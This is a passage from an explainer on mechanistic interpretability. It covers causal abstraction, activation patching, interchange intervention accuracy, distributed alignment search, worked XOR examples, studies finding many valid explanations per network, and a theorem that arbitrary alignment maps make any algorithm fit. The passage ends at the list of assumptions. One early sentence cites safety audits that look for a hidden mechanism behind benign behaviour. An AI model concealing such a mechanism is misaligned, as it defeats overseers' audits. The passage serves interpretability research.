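# When many causal explanations fit one neural network, and what a shared explanation says about two systems

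## What does it mean for a causal model to explain a trained network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs and which parts of the network perform it. They often explain a network with a small causal model, which consists of a few variables and rules for how each depends on the others. Such a model doesn't specify the system's material or size, so a researcher can try the same model on two different networks, or on a brain and an AI system. If it fits both, this raises the question of whether the two systems are organized alike.

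Behaviour alone cannot show whether a causal model explains a trained network, because networks with identical input-output behaviour may reach their outputs by different internal routes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, demonstrate this with two tiny systems, a recurrent network of four noisy units, whose activity loops back on itself, and a feed-forward chain, in which activity only moves forward. At a fixed delay, the two respond to every input with the same probabilities, so they cannot be distinguished by any number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay. Recording a single interior unit identifies the correct system with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. They argue that the difference matters to safety audits that look for a hidden mechanism behind benign behaviour, and to assessments of machine consciousness based on whether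 a system has the internal organization that scientific theories associate with experience.

So the comparison has to rest on what happens inside. The usual evidence there is that a causal model has passed a test on the network, and how strong that evidence is depends on the details of the test.

### Networks as causal models

A feed-forward neural network consists of layers of units, each holding one number called its activation. Each layer computes its activations by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and then, usually, applying a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, but it doesn't constrain what the layers in between represent, so researchers have to investigate that separately. The activations of a layer with $d$ units form a single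 point in a $d$-dimensional space, the activity space. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are more complex, but the same description applies once one picks a layer and a position in the text, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) do in *Parasite Features*.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention holds one variable at a chosen value, overriding its mechanism and leaving the others alone. Running the model forward then shows what changes. A neural network satisfies this definition, with its units as the variables and its weighted sums as the mechanisms. Explaining a network therefore means relating two causal models. The low-level model is the network itself, whose details can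 all be inspected, though few of them mean anything to a reader. The high-level model is one a person can understand.

Most experiments in this field use the interchange intervention, often called activation patching. The experimenter runs the system on one input, the source, and records the value of some internal part. The experimenter then runs the system on another input, the base, but overwrites that part with the recorded value and lets the rest of the computation finish. The output shows what the system would have done with the base if that part had behaved as it does on the source. The same operation can be performed on the high-level model, so the experimenter can compare the two outputs.

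### Matching variables to parts

Comparing the two sides takes a translation between them. An alignment map says which part of the network stands for which high-level variable. Constructive abstraction is a strict version of the idea: every high-level variable gets its own group of units, the groups never overlap, and units that match nothing go into a leftover group that the explanation ignores. Each group also comes with a function $\tau$ that converts its activations into a value of the variable. The high-level model $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $N$ when

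$$\tau\big(N_{i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ on groups of units that has a high-level counterpart. One can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and intervene on the model, and the answer is the same.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example, a network built by hand to solve a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is therefore yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, whether the right pair matches, and whether those two answers agree. In the network, each pair has two hidden units whose activations are equal exactly when the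 two objects are, so "these two units are equal" translates into "this pair matches". The explanation leaves out a further layer of four units, which has no counterpart in the algorithm.

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, and networks trained on realistic tasks seldom achieve it. Researchers use a score instead, interchange intervention accuracy or IIA. With one high-level variable $V$ and a finite set of inputs $X$, it is

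$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^{2}} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, N_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \,\Big]$$

Here $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when the part aligned with $V$ is set to the value it takes on source $s$, and $H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. A task with four possible inputs has 16 base-source pairs, so researchers can check them all. For a language model, they check a sample.

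When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score on those pairs only measures whether the network and the causal model agree when run normally. The score is also based on outputs. *PLOT* (2026) points out that choosing which neural sites to modify, and how, specifies an intervention but does not yet establish which activations represent which value of the variable.

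A high-level model fits a network, relative to a class of alignment maps, when some map in that class gives the model an IIA of 1 for every variable. Fit alone doesn't show that the network carries out the model's computation. As Sutter and colleagues note, matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### From units to directions

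Constructive abstraction assumes that each high-level variable has its own set of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that this assumption can fail even in a network with two hidden units that computes AND. The network's weights rotate the input $(x_1, x_2)$ by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the two hidden activations sum to more than 1.8, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. In the high-level model, one variable copies the first input, another copies the second, and the output is their conjunction.

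If we align the copy of the first input with the first hidden unit, and use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, both copies in the model become true, so the model outputs "true". In the network, the first hidden unit takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second keeps the value 0.94 from the base. Their sum, 1.54, is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false" and the model does not fit.

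The failure comes from the choice of axes. If we rotate the two hidden coordinates back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates exactly equal the first and second inputs. If we swap values along these coordinates and then rotate forward again, the hidden layer has the same values as it does on input (1, 1). Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the causal model requires. Every other swap also agrees with the model. The network therefore does encode both variables, but along directions in activity space that each involve both units.

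This is a distributed interchange intervention. For a hidden state $h^b$ on the base and $h^s$ on the source, and a rotation $R$, the network continues from

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big( \mathrm{Proj}_{0}\big(R\,h^{b}\big) + \mathrm{Proj}_{V}\big(R\,h^{s}\big) \Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{V}$ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to $V$ and $\mathrm{Proj}_{0}$ keeps the rest. Different variables still get separate parts, but the parts are now perpendicular subspaces of activity space, and a single unit can contribute to several of them.

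A researcher can see the right rotation in the AND network by looking at the weights, but has to search for it in a trained network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. The researcher freezes the network and the high-level model, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable may occupy. The search starts from some rotation, performs distributed swaps on many base-source pairs, and measures how far the network's outputs are from those the high-level model gives after the matching swaps. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce that gap, and repeats. Because the search optimizes the same agreement that IIA later measures, a high score partly reflects how hard the researcher searched.

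Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried it on a three-layer network that they had trained to perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality. For the algorithm that computes both equalities, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, with 16 hidden units and eight dimensions for the intervention. A brute-force search over groups of units got no further than 0.60. A competing model, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, never rose above 0.55, near chance, although it too solves the task perfectly on paper. So the method can turn down a wrong hypothesis about a trained network. (The scores are for the data on which the rotation was learned, and each is the best of three runs.)

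Their other experiment shows that a subspace can get a perfect score for a variable without storing the variable itself. The network was BERT, an older language model, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether the one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "animal". A further rotation inside that subspace split it into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. On hierarchical equality, the same check failed to split the left pair's equality into object identities, which is good evidence that the network trained on that task computes the relation itself.

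Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights that had never learned the task. The search failed in small networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer gives the search many accidental directions to choose from. They interpret the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the results for the large ones are less reassuring.

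The method has become a standard tool. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for instance, uses it to study how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts. Which translations to allow remains unsettled. Rotations reflect the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. Invertible linear maps are slightly more general because they can also stretch and skew. Some networks seem to need more than either. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the position. In 2025 they knew of no such nonlinear variable in a pretrained large language model. A year later, Sutter and colleagues saw growing evidence that networks encode features nonlinearly, but warned that any network matches any algorithm if arbitrary one-to-one maps are allowed. Lorenz and Tull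 (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on which of the closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation.

### Two algorithms for XOR

The smallest task on which two sensible algorithms part ways is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs A and B is true. Algorithm P computes

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

with two intermediate variables, *either* (A OR B) and *both* (A AND B). Algorithm Q computes

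(A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B)

and its intermediate variables are *only-A* and *only-B*. As recipes for getting from input to output they are equally good.

Now take a network made by hand, with two hidden units. The unit $h_1$ is 1 when at least one input is 1, and $h_2$ is 1 when both are. The output is 1 when $h_1 - h_2$ exceeds 0.5.

| Input AB | $h_1$ (*either*) | $h_2$ (*both*) | *only-A* | *only-B* | Output |
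|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We align *either* with $h_1$ and *both* with $h_2$. After a swap on $h_1$, the hidden layer holds the source's value of *either* and the base's value of *both*. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is 1 when only *either* is true, 0 when the two values are equal, and −1 when only *both* is true. The network therefore outputs 1 only when *either* is true and *both* is false, which is P's rule, so the network and the model agree on all 16 base-source pairs. Swaps on $h_2$ give the same four combinations, so the 16 pairs there agree too. P therefore fits the network with an IIA of 1 for each variable.

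No input produces the combination (0, 1), because two bits cannot both be 1 unless at least one is. It arises only under intervention, for instance when the base is 11 and $h_1$ takes its value from 00. Under P, the output should then be 0, and the network does output 0. This agreement is evidence we could not have obtained by observing the network run normally.

Q, by contrast, fails however *only-A* is aligned with the hidden layer. With 00 as the base, swapping in *only-A* from source 10 must give an output of 1, because Q sets *only-A* to 1 for that source. Swapping it in from source 01 must leave the output at 0, because Q sets *only-A* to 0. But both sources put the hidden layer in the same state, (1, 0), so anything copied from that layer is the same for both, whichever unit or direction it comes from and however complicated the translation. The network therefore gives the same output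 in both runs, and one of those outputs must differ from what Q requires. *Causal Abstraction* states the general rule that if two inputs produce the same internal state and the high-level model needs that state to mean different things, the abstraction does not hold for that alignment.

Grouping the pairs that the hidden layer cannot distinguish shows that no alignment for Q gets more than 11 of the 16 pairs right for either variable, an IIA of about 0.69. This is no better than a "swap" that copies nothing, which also gets 11 right because under Q the proper swap changes the answer on only five pairs. The same holds for P. An IIA between chance and 1 therefore means little unless one knows what a swap that copies nothing would score.

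A network for Q is just as easy to build. Let $h_1$ be A AND NOT B, let $h_2$ be NOT A AND B, and let the output be 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.5. Q fits this network, but P doesn't, because 00 and 11 share the hidden state (0, 0), while P needs the variable *either* to differ between them. The two networks have the same truth table, but at this level of detail each has an explanation that doesn't fit the other. If all trained networks were like this, the opening question would be easy to answer, because a model that fits would identify one way of organizing a network.

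However, Q fails on the first network only because 01 and 10 produce exactly the same hidden state. A larger layer with learned weights usually keeps the two states at least slightly apart, and Sutter and colleagues, citing earlier proofs, assume that transformers send different inputs to different hidden states. Once the states differ, this argument no longer rules anything out, and a sufficiently flexible alignment map can use the difference.

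### Rivals, levels and labels

Statisticians call a model identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so that one could recover the true values from unlimited observations. If the data depend only on the sum of two parameters, no amount of data will reveal either one separately, and the model is non-identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. They found that many explanations met these standards in small networks trained on XOR.

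An explanation in their sense consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. Researchers can start with an algorithm and search for where it runs, as in DAS, or start with a circuit and interpret it afterwards. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that leads from inputs to outputs and reproduces the network's behaviour on the task. The natural score for a circuit is its error, the share of inputs on which the circuit running alone gives a different output from the whole network. Circuits can differ between networks that behave identically. He and colleagues examined 30 recurrent networks, all perfectly accurate at tracking whether a sequence so far contains an odd number of 1s. They looked for the smallest set of units that carried this variable, which is narrower than a full circuit. At a threshold of 90% success under interchange interventions, ten networks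 needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

Finding several explanations of one network is often harmless and does not always mean the method has failed. Some explanations differ only in their labels. For example, if we replace *either* in algorithm P with *neither* and adjust the final rule to match, the new version makes the same claims about the network. Méloux and colleagues do not count such swaps of 0 and 1 as separate interpretations.

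Other explanations differ in their level of detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any alignment can be broken down into dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. If we drop *both* from P, so that the output depends directly on A, B and *either*, the resulting model still fits the first XOR network but gives less detail. Similarly, in the hierarchical equality experiment, a model with only the left pair's equality as a variable reached an IIA of 0.99 in the network with 32 hidden units. This does not challenge the model with both equalities, which contains the smaller model.

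Differences in location are harder to judge. If we add a layer to the XOR network that merely copies $h_1$ and $h_2$, P fits at both layers. A single account covers both placements, in which the network computes *either* and *both* in one layer and carries them through the next. Yet the placements conflict under the rule used by Méloux and colleagues, who treat two explanations as incompatible if they posit different algorithms or embed the same algorithm in different subspaces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a related observation about Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, where structurally distinct circuits implement identical functions. It likens this to degeneracy in biology, in which structurally different elements perform the same function. Different placements disagree only when no single account of what the network computes, and where, can accommodate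 them.

Some translations between causal models change more than the variables' labels. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a variant of the hierarchical equality circuit in which one variable records whether the left pair match and another holds the final answer, computed directly from all four objects. You can work out whether the right pair match by comparing those two variables, so the variant carries the same information as the original circuit, and a one-to-one translation converts each into the other. But no variable in the variant holds the right pair's equality. To imitate a simple intervention on the left pair's equality in the original, an experimenter has to rewrite the rules for both variables of the variant. Geiger, Harding and Icard make whether the variant implements the original depend on a class of suitable translations, so the difficulty becomes deciding which translations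 are suitable.

P and Q are clearly rival explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. P's variables take the same values on 01 and 10, where Q's differ, and Q's take the same values on 00 and 11, where P's differ. Neither set of variables can therefore be computed from the other, and dropping, merging or renaming variables can't turn one algorithm into the other. P and Q do share a coarser model, the table from inputs to output with no intermediate variables. Any two systems that behave alike share that model, however differently they are built, so we learn nothing from the fact that two systems share a model unless we know how much detail the model has.

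## How many explanations fit one small network?

Algorithms P and Q could not both fit the same hand-made XOR network, because each network stored only its two variables and stored them exactly. Networks that learn a task from data do not store variables as cleanly. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list and test all the candidate explanations, which is infeasible for a language model. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons (units) each, and one output, and it computes XOR without error.

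They found that more than one circuit can reproduce the network's behaviour, a circuit can have more than one interpretation, more than one algorithm can fit the network, and the same algorithm can fit in more than one place. How much this matters depends on what they counted as an explanation.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

In the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues took subsets of the network's neurons and connections, deleted everything else, and ran each subset as its own network. They called a subset a perfect circuit if it gave the right answer on all their validation data.

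They then tried to read each perfect circuit as a diagram of logic gates, one gate per neuron. A gate outputs 0 or 1, whereas a neuron's activation can be any number, so each neuron needs a cut. Activations above the cut count as 1 and those below it as 0. Working forward from the inputs, they looked for cuts and gates that satisfy

$$\tau_j\big(N_j(v)\big) = g_j\big(\tau(v)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the activations of the neurons that feed neuron $j$, $N_j(v)$ is the activation they produce in neuron $j$, $\tau$ and $\tau_j$ apply the cuts, and $g_j$ is the gate. This condition resembles the one for constructive abstraction, but it involves no interventions and only has to hold for activations that occur when the circuit runs on ordinary inputs.

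The second search reverses the order and starts from the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 Boolean formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep. For each formula, they tried every way of assigning the intermediate gates to groups of neurons and computed the IIA. An assignment, or mapping, is perfect if the IIA is 1 for every gate. They counted only the perfect mappings they classed as minimal, so that nested groups of neurons would not each add to the total. Unlike the first search, this one uses interchange interventions, which makes it stricter.

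### The counts for XOR

In the main example they tried only two candidate formulas, and both fit. These are P and Q, except that P's variable *both* appears as its negation. The appendix gives a fuller listing for another XOR network of the same size, on which they tried all 56 formulas.

| | Main example | Appendix network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations per circuit (average) | 536 | 1,936 |
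| Interpretations in total | about 45,500 | 114,230 |
| Candidate algorithms tried | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms that fit | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect minimal mappings | 159 | 12 |

The circuit-first search, which uses no interventions, produces more than 99% of the explanations in each network. The main example also has an unusually large number of mappings, 159. When Méloux and colleagues compared training with and without noise, their networks averaged fewer than three fitting algorithms and about ten mappings each.

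### Why one neuron can pass for several gates

Many of the interpretations exist because the cut can move. The appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one small circuit, which has neurons $a$ and $b$ in its first hidden layer and $c$ and $d$ in its second. Each neuron has two possible cuts, and the resulting gates show how its activations are ordered over the four inputs.

| Neuron | Inputs, from lowest activation to highest | Meaning of 1 at the lower cut | Meaning of 1 at the higher cut |
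|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 11; then 01 and 10; then 00 | not both (cut at −0.003) | neither (0.321) |
| $b$ | 11; then 01 and 10; then 00 | not both (0.230) | neither (0.693) |
| $c$ | 01 and 10; then 00; then 11 | A and B are equal (0.151) | both (0.397) |
| $d$ | 11; then 00; then 01 and 10 | not both (0.777) | A and B differ (0.987) |

Neuron $a$ has three levels of activation, but a logic gate has only two output values. If we cut below the middle level, the neuron is 0 only on 11, so it is a NAND gate. If we cut above the middle level, it is 1 only on 00, so it is a NOR gate. The consistency test allows either cut.

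The choices constrain each other. If $a$ and $b$ both meant "not both", the second layer would receive the same bits on 00 as on 01, but those inputs need different answers. One must therefore mean "not both" and the other "neither", which leaves two options. In the second layer, three of the four combinations work. The fourth fails because $c$ would mean "both" and $d$ "not both", which are opposites and together carry only one bit. Two options in the first layer and three in the second give six ways of placing the cuts.

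The other factor of four comes from combinations of bits that never occur. When $a$ means "not both" and $b$ means "neither", no input gives $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. At its higher cut, $c$ can then be either a NOR gate or a gate that negates $a$ and ignores $b$, because the two differ only on that missing combination. The appendix counts them as separate interpretations. An interchange intervention could show which gate is right by giving $a$ its value on 11 and $b$ its value on 00, which produces the missing combination. Some of the large counts therefore arise because ordinary inputs can't distinguish between such gates.

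The appendix also shows part of what interventions would change. All 12 perfect mappings put AND or its negation on neuron $b$, never on $a$. No perfect mapping supports the half of the 24 interpretations that reverse these roles. The comparison is slightly unequal, since the interpretations describe the isolated circuit and IIA tests the whole network. All 24 interpretations have P's two variables in the first layer, under some choice of labels, and none uses *only-A* or *only-B*.

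### Width, tasks and training

Méloux and colleagues found more explanations when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. A larger network could in principle have fewer explanations, since most of its neurons could be idle. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. The circuit figures are lower bounds because circuits become too numerous to list, so the search covered only those that omit more than 30% of the network's components.

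*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks trained on Boolean tasks, also reports many more equivalent circuits in wider layers. Methods that push a network towards sparser structure were only weakly related to uniqueness. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, so a network with many circuits doesn't necessarily have several mechanisms.

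The number of circuits grows with network size for a general reason. Suppose that each connection adds some amount to a final sum and the answer depends on whether the sum is above a threshold. Every extra connection doubles the number of subsets, and among so many subsets, some with little in common will have nearly the same sum. If the original sum is well above the threshold, those subsets all give the same answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a version of this for large language models, on the assumption that they behave roughly linearly on a small scale. It also describes a search for such circuits that penalizes overlap between them. On a range of standard tasks, the search found several accurate circuits with little shared structure. One circuit had only three connections, none of which was indispensable.

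Training one network on several tasks reduces the number of explanations, which is the opposite of the effect of widening it. Méloux and colleagues kept the width at three and trained networks to compute up to six logic gates in parallel, expecting each task to rely on a smaller part of the network. In both searches, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four tasks and did not change significantly after that.

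Other details of training mattered less. Training stops once the error drops below a cutoff, and cutoffs from 0.1 down to 0.000001 made little difference. The surplus of explanations therefore doesn't seem to come from networks having only roughly learned XOR. At cutoffs of 0.00001 and below, somewhat fewer algorithms fitted, while the number of places per algorithm stayed the same. Noise on the training inputs had no significant effect on the algorithm-first counts. In the circuit-first search, it cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Even untrained networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had more than one explanation.

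Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It had 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by layers of three, three, three and one. They analysed these four small final layers as a separate network and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. Any working circuit in the early layers, including the complete set of those layers, can be joined to any of the 3,209, so the full network has at least that many circuits. The argument is sound, but it demonstrates multiple circuits only in the final layers, which are about as small as the XOR networks, and they did not test which algorithms fit under intervention.

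### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

The circuit counts also depend on how parts are removed. Méloux and colleagues delete everything outside the circuit, but deletion can mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested 12 neurons in a small Qwen language model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons supplied a constant that the answer depended on, and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city. Some of the subsets that failed in the XOR networks may also have lacked only a constant, so a different way of removing parts could raise or lower the circuit count.

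In a further experiment, Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in 12 neurons' activations from the question about the intermediate step usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Of the 28 cases in which the full group changed the answer, 17 had two non-overlapping subsets that each changed it alone. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and such pairs were rarer when the model was more confident of its original answer (though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results). One would expect this if the answer changes when the sum of many small contributions passes a threshold. The subsets push the same sum in the same direction, so they don't describe different algorithms.

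*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests that reading more directly. The task was to copy a sequence of tokens, the units of text a language model works with. The experimenters extracted 75 circuits, some for common tokens and others for rare ones. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests can detect differences, as they did in small transformers trained to follow two distinct rules. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports a different result for its alternative circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable.

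### Labels, placements and rivals

The algorithm-first counts are far smaller and rest on interventions, but they too include explanations that don't compete. Of the four formulas that fit the appendix network, one is P, with the gates A OR B and NOT (A AND B). Another is

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

Its gates are P's gates with 0 and 1 swapped, and they fit on the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues meant to exclude trivial variations such as negated gates, but their list includes this pair. The other two formulas also differ from each other only by this swap. They compute XOR from P's gates, then combine the result with A OR B again, which never changes the answer on an ordinary input. So the four formulas amount to P, with or without a redundant step.

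The redundant step does matter under intervention. If the base input is 00 and the OR gate's value is copied from 01, P requires an output of 1, but the longer formula requires 0 because its other branch keeps the value that 00 gives it. The appendix lists the same neuron for this gate in both formulas, and one neuron can't meet both requirements. Presumably the search linked the two occurrences of the OR gate in the longer formula, since otherwise one of the perfect scores must be wrong.

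The rest of the 12 mappings come from placing the variables on different neurons. P fits with AND on one particular neuron and OR on either of two others. This can happen, for example, in a hand-made network where $u$ and $w$ are both 1 when at least one input is 1, $v$ is 2 minus the number of inputs that are 1, and the output is 1 when $u + v + w$ exceeds 2.5.

| Input AB | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | Sum | Output |
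|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If we align *both* with $v$ and *either* with $u$ or with $w$, the IIA is 1 for each variable. But IIA swaps one variable at a time, and each of these alignments fails when we swap the two variables together. For example, if we take the two variables from 01, with 00 as the base, P requires an output of 1. With *either* on $u$, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0, so the network outputs 0. If we align *either* with $u$ and $w$ together, every single and joint swap agrees with P. The network stores *either* twice and needs both copies, and each single-neuron alignment includes only one.

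This makes the averages harder to interpret. If relabelled pairs are common, an average of fewer than three fitting formulas per network may represent little more than one algorithm. A network that ran P in a single place would already have two mappings on the list, so we learn little from the fact that fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one mapping.

Relabelling can't explain the main example, though, because P and Q are genuine rivals and both reached an IIA of 1 there. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post, shows how two such rivals can both fit a hand-built network. The network has three hidden neurons, where $h_1$ copies A, $h_2$ copies B and $h_3$ is 1 when A and B are both 1. It outputs 1 when $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ exceeds 0.5. Under Q, *only-A* is $h_1 - h_3$ and *only-B* is $h_2 - h_3$. Their sum is the quantity the network compares with 0.5, so the output neuron is an OR gate. Under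 P, *not both* is $1 - h_3$ and *either* is $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$. Their sum is the same quantity plus 1, which the network in effect compares with 1.5, so the same output neuron is an AND gate.

Both readings hold whether we swap one variable or both at once, because any two values of *only-A* and *only-B* add up to at least 1 unless both are 0, and any two values of P's variables add up to 2 only if both are 1. Testing variables jointly, which exposed the partial placements of P, therefore doesn't separate P from Q here. Q depends on directions that mix neurons, since both of its variables use $h_3$, and no assignment of those variables to separate groups of neurons would fit. In the trained network of Méloux and colleagues, both algorithms fit under a narrower class of translations, which assigns variables to groups of neurons, but the scores cover only one variable at a time. Their averages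 also don't distinguish rival algorithms from relabelled ones, so they don't show how often a trained network fits both P and Q.

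## What happens if any translation between network and algorithm is allowed?

The fits described so far used narrow kinds of alignment map. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons, and DAS matches them to directions in activity space. The definition of causal abstraction requires neither, and some networks seem to encode variables in ways that no rotation would reveal, so a researcher may well want to allow more kinds of map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any alignment map is allowed, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task.

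### A lookup table for Q

Without restrictions, an alignment map can be any reversible function $\phi$ that gives each hidden state its own set of coordinates. A swap works as in DAS, with $\phi$ in place of the rotation. We can define $\phi$ one state at a time, like a lookup table, whereas a rotation has to turn the whole activity space in the same way.

We can try this on the hand-made XOR network that P fitted and Q did not, in which $h_1$ stores *either*, $h_2$ stores *both* and the output is 1 when $h_1 - h_2$ exceeds 0.5. Q failed because the inputs 01 and 10 had the same hidden state. Suppose we add a third unit, $h_3$, which is 0.01 when A is 1 and 0 otherwise, but do not connect it to the output. The network computes its output exactly as before, but its four hidden states are now all different: (0, 0, 0) for 00, (1, 0, 0) for 01, (1, 0, 0.01) for 10 and (1, 1, 0.01) for 11.

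To build a map for Q, we give each of these states three new coordinates: the value of *only-A*, the value of *only-B*, and a remainder that records which input produced the state. Swaps mix coordinates from different inputs, so they can produce any of 16 combinations (two values of *only-A*, two of *only-B* and four remainders). Only four of the 16 occur on ordinary inputs. We are free to choose the hidden state for each of the other 12, so we pick one that no input produces and that gives the output Q requires. Many such states exist because the output does not depend on $h_3$. For any number $k$, the state (1, 0, $k$) gives an output of 1 and (0, 0, $k$) gives 0.

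Here is one such table. Each column heading gives the values of *only-A* and *only-B*, then the output Q requires. The states in bold occur on ordinary inputs, and we invented the others.

| Remainder | 0, 0 (output 0) | 0, 1 (output 1) | 1, 0 (output 1) | 1, 1 (output 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | **(0, 0, 0)** | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 3) |
| 01 | (0, 0, 4) | **(1, 0, 0)** | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 6) |
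| 10 | (0, 0, 7) | (1, 0, 8) | **(1, 0, 0.01)** | (1, 0, 9) |
| 11 | **(1, 1, 0.01)** | (1, 0, 10) | (1, 0, 11) | (1, 0, 12) |

Suppose the base is 00 and we copy *only-A* from 10. The base has the values 0, 0 and the source has 1, 0, so the swap gives 1, 0 with the remainder 00. The table maps this combination to the hidden state (1, 0, 2), and the network outputs 1, as Q requires. If we copy *only-A* from 01 instead, the values stay at 0, 0 and the hidden state at (0, 0, 0), and the network correctly outputs 0. Q could not account for this pair of sources in the two-unit network.

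Every other swap works too, because we filled in the table to make it work. Q gets all 16 base-source pairs right for *only-A* and all 16 for *only-B*. It also passes every joint swap, the test that exposed the partial placements of P in the previous section.

The same recipe gives P a table. Each column is a pair of values for *either* and *both*. The required output is 1 only in the column for 1, 0, which contains the inputs 01 and 10. P also scores 16 of 16 for each variable. P already fitted this network without a table, but a table would also make it fit the hand-made network for Q if an idle third unit were added to separate the two inputs that network merges.

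The idle unit therefore raises Q's best score from 11 to 16, and would do the same if its value were 0.000001 instead of 0.01. Under arbitrary maps, Q's fit depends on whether the hidden states differ at all, even if the network never uses the difference. We also did Q's last step ourselves by computing *only-A* OR *only-B* for each column and picking hidden states to match. The network only had to distinguish the inputs and provide enough hidden states for each output.

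### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues' proof does this for any algorithm, one layer at a time. In each layer that holds variables, they first assign coordinates to the hidden states that arise before any swap in that layer, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the state. A variable's coordinate is therefore enough to determine its value, and the spare coordinates are enough to determine everything computed earlier. They then send each mixed state to an unused hidden state from which the rest of the network produces the required output. If later layers keep these states apart, the map for the next layer can recover what has happened so far and continue from there.

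The theorem covers the swaps that researchers perform in practice, which copy values from runs on real inputs. It also covers nested swaps, in which the source run already includes a swap. It does not cover setting a variable's coordinates to arbitrary numbers. The five assumptions are as follows.

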